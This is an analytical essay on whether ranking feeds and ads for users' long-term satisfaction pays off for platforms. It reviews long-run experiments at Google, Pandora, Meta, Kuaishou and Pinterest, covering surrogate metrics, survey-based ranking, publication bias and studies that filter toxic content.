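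The paper's claim that showing fewer advertisements would be profitable rests on an estimate of long-term revenue. Gwern points out that if nothing else changed, clicks per advertisement would have to double to make up for a 50% cut, but the published graph shows a rise of at most 20%. He guesses that people searched 50–70% more. However, the graph covers only one of the several launches that together produced the cut, and the price of a click may also have risen. According to Google's slides, higher minimum prices, one of its tools for removing advertisements, also raise what advertisers pay. The published figures are therefore compatible with a gain in revenue but are not enough to calculate it.

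The cut was also less risky than it sounds. One Google employee who worked on display advertising, writing in a personal capacity, said mobile was only about 10% of traffic in 2013 and much less of revenue. Google was willing to act on a long-run estimate in this case, but it might not have halved the advertisements in its main business on the same evidence.

The study found no significant learned effect on the number of users or on how many tasks each brought to Google search. The team suspected that Google's attention to quality explained this, since experiments on other sites had suggested that overall use could change. The measured gain came mainly from people's willingness to click on advertisements, which does not show that users return to a service that treats them better. The study is nevertheless often cited for effects it did not find, as in *Focus on the Long-term* (Linden, 2022),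 which summarises it as showing that extra advertisements reduce retention, among other harms.

Google's slides describe another set of quality changes, code-named Melting Pot, that greatly reduced the number of advertisements. Revenue per thousand searches fell sharply and recovered after several weeks, while total revenue took several months to recover. Users also learned to search about 0.4% more. The slides are undated, so they don't show whether Google runs more or fewer advertisements now than in 2015. Google still keeps users in the same experimental group for long periods to look for learning, as it did for 78 days in the experiment behind its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025).

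### Pandora's 21-month test

Pandora, an American music streaming service, ran an even longer experiment from June 2014 to April 2016. It tested nine combinations of the number of advertising breaks per hour and the number of advertisements per break. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data from almost 35 million listeners, including people who joined during the test.

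The group with the fewest advertisements heard about 2.7 per hour and the group with the most heard 5.0. By the final month, the group with the fewest was listening 1.8% more than the control group, and the group with the most was listening 2.9% less. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. This effect grew for a year and leveled off after 12 to 15 months, at about three times what a one-month test would have shown. Only 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came almost equally from people using it on fewer days and people who stopped listening altogether.

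If advertising prices had held steady, playing one more advertisement per hour would have raised Pandora's revenue even after the full long-run loss of listening. The control group heard about 3.6 per hour, so one more is an increase of roughly 28%. With 2.1% less listening, Pandora would still play about 25% more advertisements in total. More advertisements also pushed some listeners into paying for the version without them. A short test would have badly underestimated the harm to listening, but on this rough calculation it would have got the direction of the revenue effect right.

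On some services, the damage appears in less than a year. LinkedIn varied the number of advertisements in its mobile feed for three months, and by Gwern's account most of the drop in use came early. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found that people who saw intrusive advertisements on Yahoo's front page visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and that the reduction continued over sixty days.

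### Fewer notifications

Notifications are closer to ranking than advertisements are, because a system must choose which few of many possible messages to send. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team about a test that Facebook ran for more than a year, in which one group received only relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

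One likely reason is that people who receive too many unwanted messages stop reading them. Yan notes in *Push Notifications* that they may also disable notifications or delete the app, and the firm then permanently loses a way to reach them. Each unnecessary message brings a few visits today but makes people less likely to read later ones. Adding prompts shows the opposite pattern. Pinterest found that badges on its app icon raised daily active users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% in the long run.

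Instagram found a way to send fewer messages without accepting an initial loss. It used to decide whether to send a daily digest of stories by predicting whether the person would click on it. Meta explains that this sent many digests to active users who would have opened Instagram anyway. Engineers therefore ran an experiment that dropped half of the eligible digests at random, and trained a model to predict the difference each one made:

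benefit of sending = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

Suppose the digest raises one user's chance of visiting from 95% to 96%, and that user clicks on three digests in ten. It raises another user's chance from 40% to 46%, but that user clicks on only one in ten. The old model would favour the first user, although the digest brings six times as many extra visits from the second. By sending only digests with a high predicted benefit, Instagram sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. Meta (2025) also describes a separate layer that penalises notifications that are too similar to recent ones.

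The Instagram model corrects a different error from the one in the Facebook test. It stops the firm from crediting a message with visits that would have happened anyway, and a short experiment can measure those visits. But the model would still miss fatigue that builds slowly if "active" meant active within the next few days.

### When does the answer change sign?

The Facebook case is unusual. The workshop participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and suspected that reversals are over-represented in public accounts because they make better stories. An analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that launch decisions made after two weeks matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

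However, the participants named three exceptions: aggressive monetisation in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. The last exception includes much of what a firm would do to serve its users' considered preferences. YouTube, for example, demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for one group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

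Reversals are also rare partly because of how firms run tests. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams are especially likely to end obviously bad treatments early. A change that loses visits in the first two weeks but would have gained them by month six is therefore seldom tested long enough to show the gain. Most long tests are of changes that already looked promising, so they are much better at detecting early gains that fade than early losses that reverse.

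### Predicting the long run from the short run

Firms cannot run every test for a year, so they look for surrogate metrics, which are short-run measures that predict long-run outcomes. The simplest is the early value of the outcome itself, such as daily active users in the first week as a guide to daily active users after six months. The workshop participants said this is often hard to beat.

A surrogate index combines several measures. Analysts fit a model to data on past users, using each person's visits, clicks and complaints in the first two weeks to predict, say, whether they will still be active in six months. Then they apply the model to both groups in a new test and compare the average predictions.

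*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what must hold for this to give the right answer, beyond the random assignment that an A/B test provides. Let S be the short-run measures, X what the firm knew about a user beforehand, A the version the user saw and Y the long-run outcome. The key assumption is surrogacy:

Y ⟂ A | S, X

Once we know a user's short-run behaviour and background, knowing which version they saw must not help us predict the outcome any better. The method also needs comparability, meaning that the relationship between short-run behaviour and the outcome is the same in the past data as in the new test.

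Surrogacy fails if a change affects people in ways that the short-run measures miss. It also fails if something else drives both short-run behaviour and the outcome. For example, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to stay, so the model overestimates how much watching makes them stay.

Suppose that in past data, each extra minute of daily viewing goes with a 0.10-point higher chance that a user is still active after six months, but only 0.04 points of this is causal. A firm turns on autoplay, which adds four minutes but also irritates people enough to lower that chance by 0.30 points. It then demotes clickbait, which removes two minutes but raises the chance by 0.30 points by increasing trust.

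| Change | Viewing | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on autoplay | +4 minutes | +0.40 points | 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14 points |
| Demote clickbait | −2 minutes | −0.20 points | −0.08 + 0.30 = +0.22 points |

The firm would launch the harmful change and reject the useful one. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that, under this paradox, short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls.

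Past data can be misleading. At Pandora, comparisons without random assignment suggested that more advertisements reduced paid subscriptions, but the experiment found that they increased them. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome because a team tries to improve it. One workshop participant gave the example of engagement on day 7 predicting engagement on day 60. A team could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would then no longer predict day-60 engagement.

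Surrogates can still be useful for choosing among ordinary changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared a two-week index with two-month results at Netflix. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also winners at two months, and these made up 65% of all two-month winners. The two methods could still agree on 95% of decisions because most changes have no clear effect and wouldn't be launched under either method. If 10 changes in 100 were winners, using the index would mean launching six or seven of them and about two others by mistake, so the methods would agree on about 95 changes. But two months is a short period for measuring long-run effects, given that Pandora's listeners took more than a year to settle.

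*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a surrogate index closely matched results based on 18 months of revenue, while targeting customers on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index and the true outcome had low statistical power, and conclude that a firm needs at least some long experiments just to check whether its surrogate works.

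### What long tests cost, and who gains

At least seven platforms have run single-feature tests for three months or more, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Such a test occupies users whom other teams want for their own tests, and engineers must keep an old version working while the rest of the product changes. If the new version is better, the control group also goes without it for longer. A longer test is not always more precise, either. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the uncertainty around a percentage change did not shrink as the weeks passed. In such cases, the firm needs more users as well as more time.

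*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, estimates user learning from how an effect changes during an ordinary test, without the extra group that Google's method requires. The estimate is more vulnerable than Google's to seasonal changes that affect the two versions differently. Where learning is significant, the usual advice is still to run the test for longer.

A long test mostly benefits people outside the team that runs it. Later teams can use the result to judge their own changes, and executives learn whether reported gains last. But a team that launched a feature after two weeks already has a recorded success, and another year of measurement can only confirm or shrink that success. A team whose change lost visits in two weeks would have to ask for a year of engineering time and testing on users to defend an apparent failure.

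Google's advertising team was in a better position than most, because both the early loss and the later gain appeared in advertising revenue. A feed team that demotes clickbait loses engagement immediately, while any gain in retention comes months later and is mixed with the effects of the firm's other launches.

Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue.

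## Does ranking by what users say they value pay?

A firm can ask users what they think of the items in a new feed instead of waiting a year to see whether the feed brings people back. YouTube has used viewers' answers in its recommendations since at least 2016. It had also changed its objective in 2012, and outsiders know more about the effects of that change.

### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

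YouTube originally designed its suggestions to get views. It admitted in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that this rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching, and gave cleavage in thumbnails as an example. In March 2012 it began to favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, and views plummeted. Business Insider reports that just as many people were visiting the site, and they were watching for longer.

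By May, average watch time had reached four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. Most of that year came before the change, so the change probably doesn't explain the whole rise. YouTube extended the policy to its search results later in 2012 and summed up its experiments as "less clicking, more watching". Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that retention rose in the long run.

Misleading thumbnails raise watch time less than they raise clicks, but people can still regret a video they watched to the end. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 YouTube also had an internal metric called "quality watch time". One of its surveys offered five answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". YouTube trains a model on the survey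 answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

YouTube's help pages list post-watch surveys as one of several signals, along with likes and the share of a video that people watch. The weights vary, and a YouTube director told PPC Land that time spent may count for more on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to give. None of these accounts gives a figure for how the move towards satisfaction affected retention or revenue.

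### What the platforms knew by 2024

At a 2024 workshop written up by Cunningham and colleagues, ranking experts discussed item-level surveys, which ask a user short questions about an item they have just been shown. Five of the seven platforms present already used these surveys for ranking. Surveys have an advantage over likes and comments because the firm chooses whom to ask. It can survey a random sample of users, whereas most likes come from a small minority.

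A firm can ask users about only a tiny fraction of what it shows them, so it must predict the remaining answers. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' real answers. Suppose it ranked by these predictions alone and showed the best 6% of candidates. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind Cunningham's trade-off curve, the predictions for those items would average two standard deviations above the mean, but the real answers would average only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 above. A weak predictor therefore limits the benefit to users and any commercial gain that follows from it.

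Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Their other surveys were not, and the correlation depended on the survey's wording and on whether retention meant sessions or views. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the relationship. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that item-level surveys are among the signals that can increase retention, based on participants' accounts of unpublished work.

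The evidence that surveys change what people see was stronger. In 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test. However, changes to ranking rarely had a detectable effect on users' satisfaction with the platform as a whole. Even a major overhaul of Facebook's feed in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

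### A question about coming back

The most detailed public evidence since then comes from *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta. They tested a question about how likely users are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

Meta collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, from people using a feed of recommended videos. It also asked separate samples two older questions, whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers) and how well it matched their interests (58,872 answers). The survey appeared at random immediately after a video, including videos that people had skipped. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who did not.

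They next tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. Their baseline model used the person's activity that day and over the previous 28 days, their reaction to the video, its topic, and details such as age group. They then added the answer to one survey question and checked whether the predictions improved. The table gives the share of correct predictions and the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who returned than to a random person who did not.

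| Information used | Correct, all users | AUC, all users | Correct, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

The question about returning improved the predictions considerably, but neither of the other questions made a statistically significant difference. Once Meta had data on a user's behavior, knowing that the user said a video was worth their time barely improved its prediction of whether they would return the next day.

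This result weakens the case that serving users' considered preferences will pay for itself, since "worth your time" comes closest of the three questions to asking about such preferences. But the result only relates one answer about one video to whether the user returned within a day. A feed full of worthwhile videos might still keep people for years by slowly changing their habits, an effect that short tests miss. Videos may also get high ratings on this question too easily. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" in particular does little to separate good items from very good ones.

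The success of the other question also calls for some caution. It mentions the platform, so people who open the app every day may answer "very likely" whatever they just watched, and people about to go on holiday may answer "unlikely". The baseline model accounts for past habits but not for plans. It would help to ask people how likely they are to open the app tomorrow without showing them a video first. If their answers predicted return visits equally well, the original question would be measuring something about the person rather than the value of the video.

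### From answers to a ranking

Only an experiment can show whether ranking by the answers brings people back. Bakhshi and colleagues first built a proxy model, which estimates the probability p that a user, if asked about a video, would say they were likely to return for more like it. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse. The model relies mainly on information the ranking system already has, such as predicted likes and past behaviour, so it can predict people's answers only to the extent that this information reveals them.

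The system then adjusts each video's ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed boost α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- If p is in between, it leaves the score alone.

With invented values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.05, one with p = 0.50 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.20 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. Meta set the thresholds so that about 80% of the videos above the upper one would get a positive answer and about 60% of those below the lower one would get a negative answer. The rule therefore demotes many videos that people would have liked, although the penalty is small when p is close to the lower threshold.

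Meta tested the rule for 14 days and reported these changes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Metric | Change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | +0.004% to +0.056% |
| Communication between users | +0.05% | +0.01% to +0.09% |
| Likes | +0.17% | +0.07% to +0.27% |
| Skipped videos | −0.19% | −0.27% to −0.10% |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47% to −1.25% |
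| Negative feedback overall | −1.53% | −1.62% to −1.43% |
| Taps on "not interested" | −2.6% | −3.9% to −1.3% |

Both the 2025 preprint and the published version label the column as percentage change but elsewhere describe the figures as percentage points. Sessions per user is a count, not a share, so its figure only makes sense as a relative change. The other figures are probably relative changes too.

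The fall in reported content is about twelve times its margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke. The gain in sessions is much less certain, since its interval almost reaches zero. The table includes only statistically significant results, and time spent is not among them, so readers can't tell whether people watched more or less.

In the preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a way to capture longer-term intentions and said it enabled a focus on "long-term value". They are more careful in the published version, saying that next-day predictions and a 14-day test do not establish effects on users' longer-run value.

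### Do firms choose the question that suits the business?

Meta's researchers designed the question by working backwards from retention, the outcome they wanted to predict. Workshop participants said that several platforms at other firms had similarly tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. A firm can also look for an innocuous question to justify demoting controversial material. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

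Choosing a survey in this way can serve a good purpose, as it did if those employees are right, but it changes what the survey measures. Suppose someone watches an hour of celebrity gossip most evenings and wishes they didn't. They could truthfully say that they are very likely to return for more and that the last video was barely worth their time. A firm that ranks by the first answer will show them more gossip. The user did give that answer, but it is a forecast of their behaviour, and is much closer to the firm's objective than to what the user would prefer on reflection.

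The two answers agree more closely for some types of content than for others. Overall, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether videos were worth the time. The correlation was 0.69 for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, but only 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion. These figures compare averages within types of content, so the agreement on single videos could be weaker. Still, they suggest that ranking by intent to return usually favours worthwhile videos too. The drop in reports and "not interested" taps also suggests that users benefited from Meta's change. Bakhshi and colleagues do not report whether people in the test found more of their videos worth the time, which would have been the most direct check.

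If a survey does not predict retention, a firm could still use it as a guardrail metric. Managers would reject changes that made the feed less worthwhile, even if those changes brought in more visits. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model intended to limit negative experiences, and treats negative feedback as a guardrail on recommendations. A guardrail protects users but need not raise revenue, so whether a firm adopts one depends on how much revenue it is willing to give up.

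### The Reels interest survey

Meta also asks people how well a video matches their interests, although this question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return. In January 2026 it described a ranking model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, based on the answers. The model boosts videos that are likely to interest the user and demotes those that are not.

Social Media Today seems to have mixed two different measures when it reported that Meta's "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. Precision, the share of videos the system marks as interesting that users agree are interesting, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Accuracy, the share of all videos that the system classifies correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Recall, the share of truly interesting videos that the system finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

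Together, these figures imply that users called about 39% of the videos interesting. Out of 1,000 videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as interesting | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, truly interesting | 178 | 260 |
| Interesting videos missed | 215 | 133 |
| Classified correctly | 595 | 715 |

A system that marked every video as uninteresting would have classified about 610 correctly, slightly more than the old rules did. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect Meta's poor starting point rather than the usefulness of surveys.

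Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta had trained the model to predict answers to that same survey, so the survey ratings are not independent evidence. Meta also says retention improved but gives no figure, test length or margin of error.

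If retention did improve, that would weaken the pessimistic reading of the earlier result. A person's answer about one video may barely predict whether they will return tomorrow, but a ranking that improves the selection of hundreds of videos could still affect whether they do. Without a figure, nobody outside Meta can tell whether this effect was larger than the 0.03% from the question about returning.

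### Asking whether people are satisfied

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks some users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" They can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains how EASQ, the system that uses these answers, copes with having very few of them. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond, so Kuaishou gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

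If Kuaishou simply mixed these answers in with its data on clicks and viewing time, they would have almost no influence on the model. EASQ therefore has a separate branch that learns only from the answers. The main model keeps learning from behaviour, and the design prevents the training of one part from overwriting the other. A further step then brings the main model's ranking closer to what users said. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

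total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

Each loss measures a kind of error, and the λs set how much the survey and alignment errors count. The alignment loss compares pairs of videos, one preferred (+) and one less preferred (−) according to the survey:

alignment loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(m₊/s₊) − log(m₋/s₋)])

Here m is the main model's score for a video, s is the survey branch's score, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the main model raises the preferred video's score relative to the other's. Li and colleagues adapted this loss from direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers. When a user opens the app, only the main model ranks the videos.

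Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of its service. Its retention measure, "7-day lifetime", rose by 0.042% in one and 0.043% in the other. Watch time rose by 0.563% and 0.456%, and the rate of "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Li and colleagues call the improvements in core metrics statistically significant but report no confidence intervals. The control group used the existing model without the extra branch, so part of the gain may have come from a larger and better-designed model rather than from the survey answers. The same design without the answers would have been the cleanest control.

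Kuaishou also asks only people who have watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. This excludes viewers who dislike a video enough to leave at once, whereas Meta's survey covered skipped videos. An answer given during a video is also an immediate reaction, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Someone may be satisfied with each of 80 videos in a row and still regret staying up to watch them. Despite these limits, other researchers have started to use the answers as ground truth. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses them to approximate users' real satisfaction when evaluating another ranking method.

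### Inferring value from behaviour

Some firms try to get closer to what users value without asking them each time. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, recruited mainly from software developer communities. They found that people often click on something they are unsure about, keep going after losing interest, and feel they have wasted their time, a pattern they call "tolerance". A system that counts every click as a success will count tolerance as interest.

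They then worked with a Chinese video service to change how its ranking model learned from clicks. A click counted as a full success only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Otherwise, the model treated the click as tolerance. In two experiments, the model counted tolerance as a sign of disinterest, and in two others as a weak sign of interest. Each experiment lasted seven days, with 80,000 users in the treatment group.

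| Treatment of tolerance | Next-day retention | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterest, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Disinterest, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The retention gains are much larger than Meta's or Kuaishou's, and in three groups people spent less time on the service even though more of them came back. But the estimates are very noisy. The daily changes in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%, and Zou and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Some of their averages also differ from the simple mean of the daily figures. For group 4, they report 0.58%, but the simple mean is 0.78%. No single group shows a gain that is clearly distinguishable from the daily variation. Across all 28 daily figures, the average gain is 0.49%, with a rough 95% interval of 0.1% to 0.9% if the days are treated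 as independent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same people appear on several days. The effect may well be real, but 0.67% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

Pinterest has run a longer and larger test. Its users save images and links, called Pins, to their own boards. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained Pinterest's ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and later return to it. They counted a Pin as revisited if the user viewed it on their board the day they saved it, or tapped it within a week. About 26% of saves were followed by a same-day view and 9% by a tap. In the ranking, the new prediction had 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

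Suppose a save has a weight of 1. One Pin has a 10% chance of being saved, and 30% of the people who save it go back to it, so these two predictions give it a score of 0.10 + 1.27 × 0.03 = 0.138. A second Pin has an 11% chance of being saved, but only 5% of savers go back, so it scores 0.11 + 1.27 × 0.0055 = 0.117. The new system ranks the first Pin higher, while the old one would have ranked the second higher on saves alone.

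The test ran from late April to late June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Active users rose by 0.10%, a statistically significant gain, while saves rose by 0.94% and total time spent by 0.39%. This is the longest and largest of these tests with a published retention figure. Pinterest has since deployed the model in its Related Pins feed.

However, whether people return to a Pin is an imperfect measure of how much they value it. People often saved Pins about parenting, health and do-it-yourself projects but returned to them less than to Pins on other subjects. They saved Pins about beauty, architecture and travel less often but returned to them more. Someone who saves instructions for a shelf, remembers them and builds the shelf may never open the Pin again. In the test, topics with a high predicted chance of being saved and revisited, such as beauty and architecture, gained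 the most saves, while health and finance lost some. The new objective may therefore favour Pins that are pleasant to look at again over useful ones that people don't need to revisit.

### What a gain of 0.03% is worth

These gains look tiny, but Meta is a very large company. Its revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion. If revenue rose in exact proportion to sessions per user, the gain from the question about returning would be worth

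0.00030 × $200 billion = $60 million a year

The confidence interval runs from 0.004% to 0.056%, which gives a range of $8 million to $112 million. The calculation gives an upper bound on the value of the measured effect, because it applies a gain from one platform's video recommendations to all of Meta's revenue, including that from its other apps. An extra session may also be shorter than average or show fewer ads, and showing more ads may lower their price. The calculation does not cover later effects. The upper bound would triple if the gain in sessions tripled over a year, as the loss of listening did at Pandora after its one-month mark, and would shrink if the novelty wore off.

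If the work takes 20 people who cost $500,000 each a year, it costs $10 million a year. Meta would make a good profit at that cost on the central estimate and roughly break even at the bottom of the range. A platform with $2 billion in revenue would gain at most $600,000 from the same improvement, so it would lose money if it had to do all the work itself. The incentive is therefore strongest for the largest firms, while smaller ones have reason to wait for published methods they can copy.

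This gain is ordinary even at Meta, since Instagram has launched routine changes on gains just as small. The evidence supports adding a survey to the ranking system, but it gives the firm little reason to put users' answers ahead of clicks and watch time. A version that users liked better but that reduced sessions by 0.04% would cancel the gain.

### The results firms don't publish

Employees of the firms concerned, or researchers working with them, wrote up every one of these experiments, and every one reports success.

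| Study | Basis for ranking | Length of test | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Predicted intent to return | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Meta, Reels | Predicted match with interests | Not stated | Improvement, no figure |
| Li and colleagues | Stated satisfaction | 7 days | 7-day lifetime +0.042% and +0.043% |
| Zou and colleagues | Viewing compared with the user's own average | 7 days | Next-day retention +0.15% to +0.67% |
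| Jiang and colleagues | Predicted save and revisit | About two months | Active users +0.10% |

Firms have little reason to write papers about surveys that failed, and the workshop participants knew of several that were unrelated to retention. This selective reporting matters most for small effects. If Meta's change had no effect on sessions, a test as noisy as this one would still show a gain of 0.03% or more about once in 80 attempts. A platform that runs thousands of experiments a year will produce many such results by chance. Even when an effect is real, the published estimate is likely to be too high, because firms are more likely to write up tests that happened to come out well.

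Failures sometimes become public through passing mentions in papers about something else. In their review of earlier research, Jiang and colleagues mention that clicks and saves fell by more than 1% when Pinterest tried to make its recommendations more diverse. They do not say how long the experiments lasted or whether users liked the more diverse feed.

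## When does a better feed reduce usage?

Outside researchers have less reason than firms to withhold a bad result, and several have found that feeds meant to help users or society reduced usage. Many of them use browser extensions, installed by volunteers, that can hide or reorder posts after the platform has sent them, so the researchers do not need the platform's cooperation.

Usage can fall when a feed gets better for the user or when it gets worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that a session can get shorter because the feed no longer holds the user's real interest or because the user feels less impulse to keep scrolling, and the firm loses the same minutes either way.

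### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube on a computer. Most had responded to Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. A browser extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants without telling them. A classifier scored each post and comment from 0 to 1, roughly the share of human raters who would call it toxic, and the extension hid anything above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of what the platforms sent and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

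| Change per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (−9.2%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−6.8%) |
| Posts and comments loaded | −16.5 (−23%) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Advertisements loaded | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−5.7%), borderline | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | Not measured |

The counts of posts and advertisements include those the extension hid, so the counts fell because people scrolled less. Facebook advertisements in the US cost $6.72 per thousand views in 2022. At that price, losing 2.3 advertisement views per user per day costs Facebook about 1.5 cents, or roughly $5.60 per user per year.

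People in the treatment group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. If only one platform filters toxic posts, it may therefore lose users' time to its rivals. It may also capture little of the benefit. The posts and comments that treated users wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, which is good for their readers but earns the platform nothing directly.

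Cunningham's account of sensitive content would predict a loss of usage, but he doubted that the loss was as large as reported. In the early version he commented on, hiding 7% of Facebook content reduced the amount people consumed by 20%. Each hidden post would then have reduced reading by more than two posts, which he called extraordinarily high. The ratio is higher still in the 2025 figures. The extension hid 4.9% of Facebook content, or about 3.5 items per person per day, and people loaded 16.5 fewer items, nearly five for each one hidden.

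He also thought the effects over time looked very weak, and he could not follow the arguments against differential attrition, which occurs when different kinds of people drop out of the two groups. The 2025 version partly addresses these concerns. About 91% of the treatment group and 87.5% of the control group stayed to the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the effect on engagement was stable from week to week. The precision is more doubtful, because when the researchers calculate uncertainty with each person as the independent unit, the fall in their overall engagement index is significant only at the 10% level, although the fall on Facebook alone is still significant at the 5% level. In the latest version, revised in May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that hiding toxic content reduced time spent, content consumption and ad views.

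A much larger study found no such loss. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. One of them, in 2023 and 2024, used a classifier to filter offensive posts and comments from the newsfeed. The researchers found no change in participation, in how much offensive content people wrote, or in visits to the platform. The sample was about 270 times as large as the one in the extension study, so chance in the Nextdoor results is unlikely to explain the difference. However, people may go to Nextdoor for local news and to Twitter for arguments, in which case removing offensive posts would matter more on Twitter. Neither study justifies a single figure for how much usage platforms in general lose by filtering.

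### Chronological and random feeds

The largest losses in usage come from switching off personalised ranking altogether. In 2020, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. By Cunningham's account, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the whole period, and he thinks the decline was probably still growing when the experiment ended. An internal Facebook test in 2018 found a loss of only 3%, but that was after just ten days.

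The chronological feed was also not clearly better for society. People saw less uncivil content, but the share of political posts rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, and the share of political news on Facebook rose by 40%. The researchers found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction.

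A TikTok-like platform in India replaced its ranking with random videos for part of a sample of 8 million users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports that exposure to toxic content, defined as hateful posts about minority groups, fell by 27%, while overall usage fell by 35%. People also shared fewer toxic posts. The paper attributes this mainly to people viewing fewer posts of any kind, and less to their becoming more reluctant to share toxic ones.

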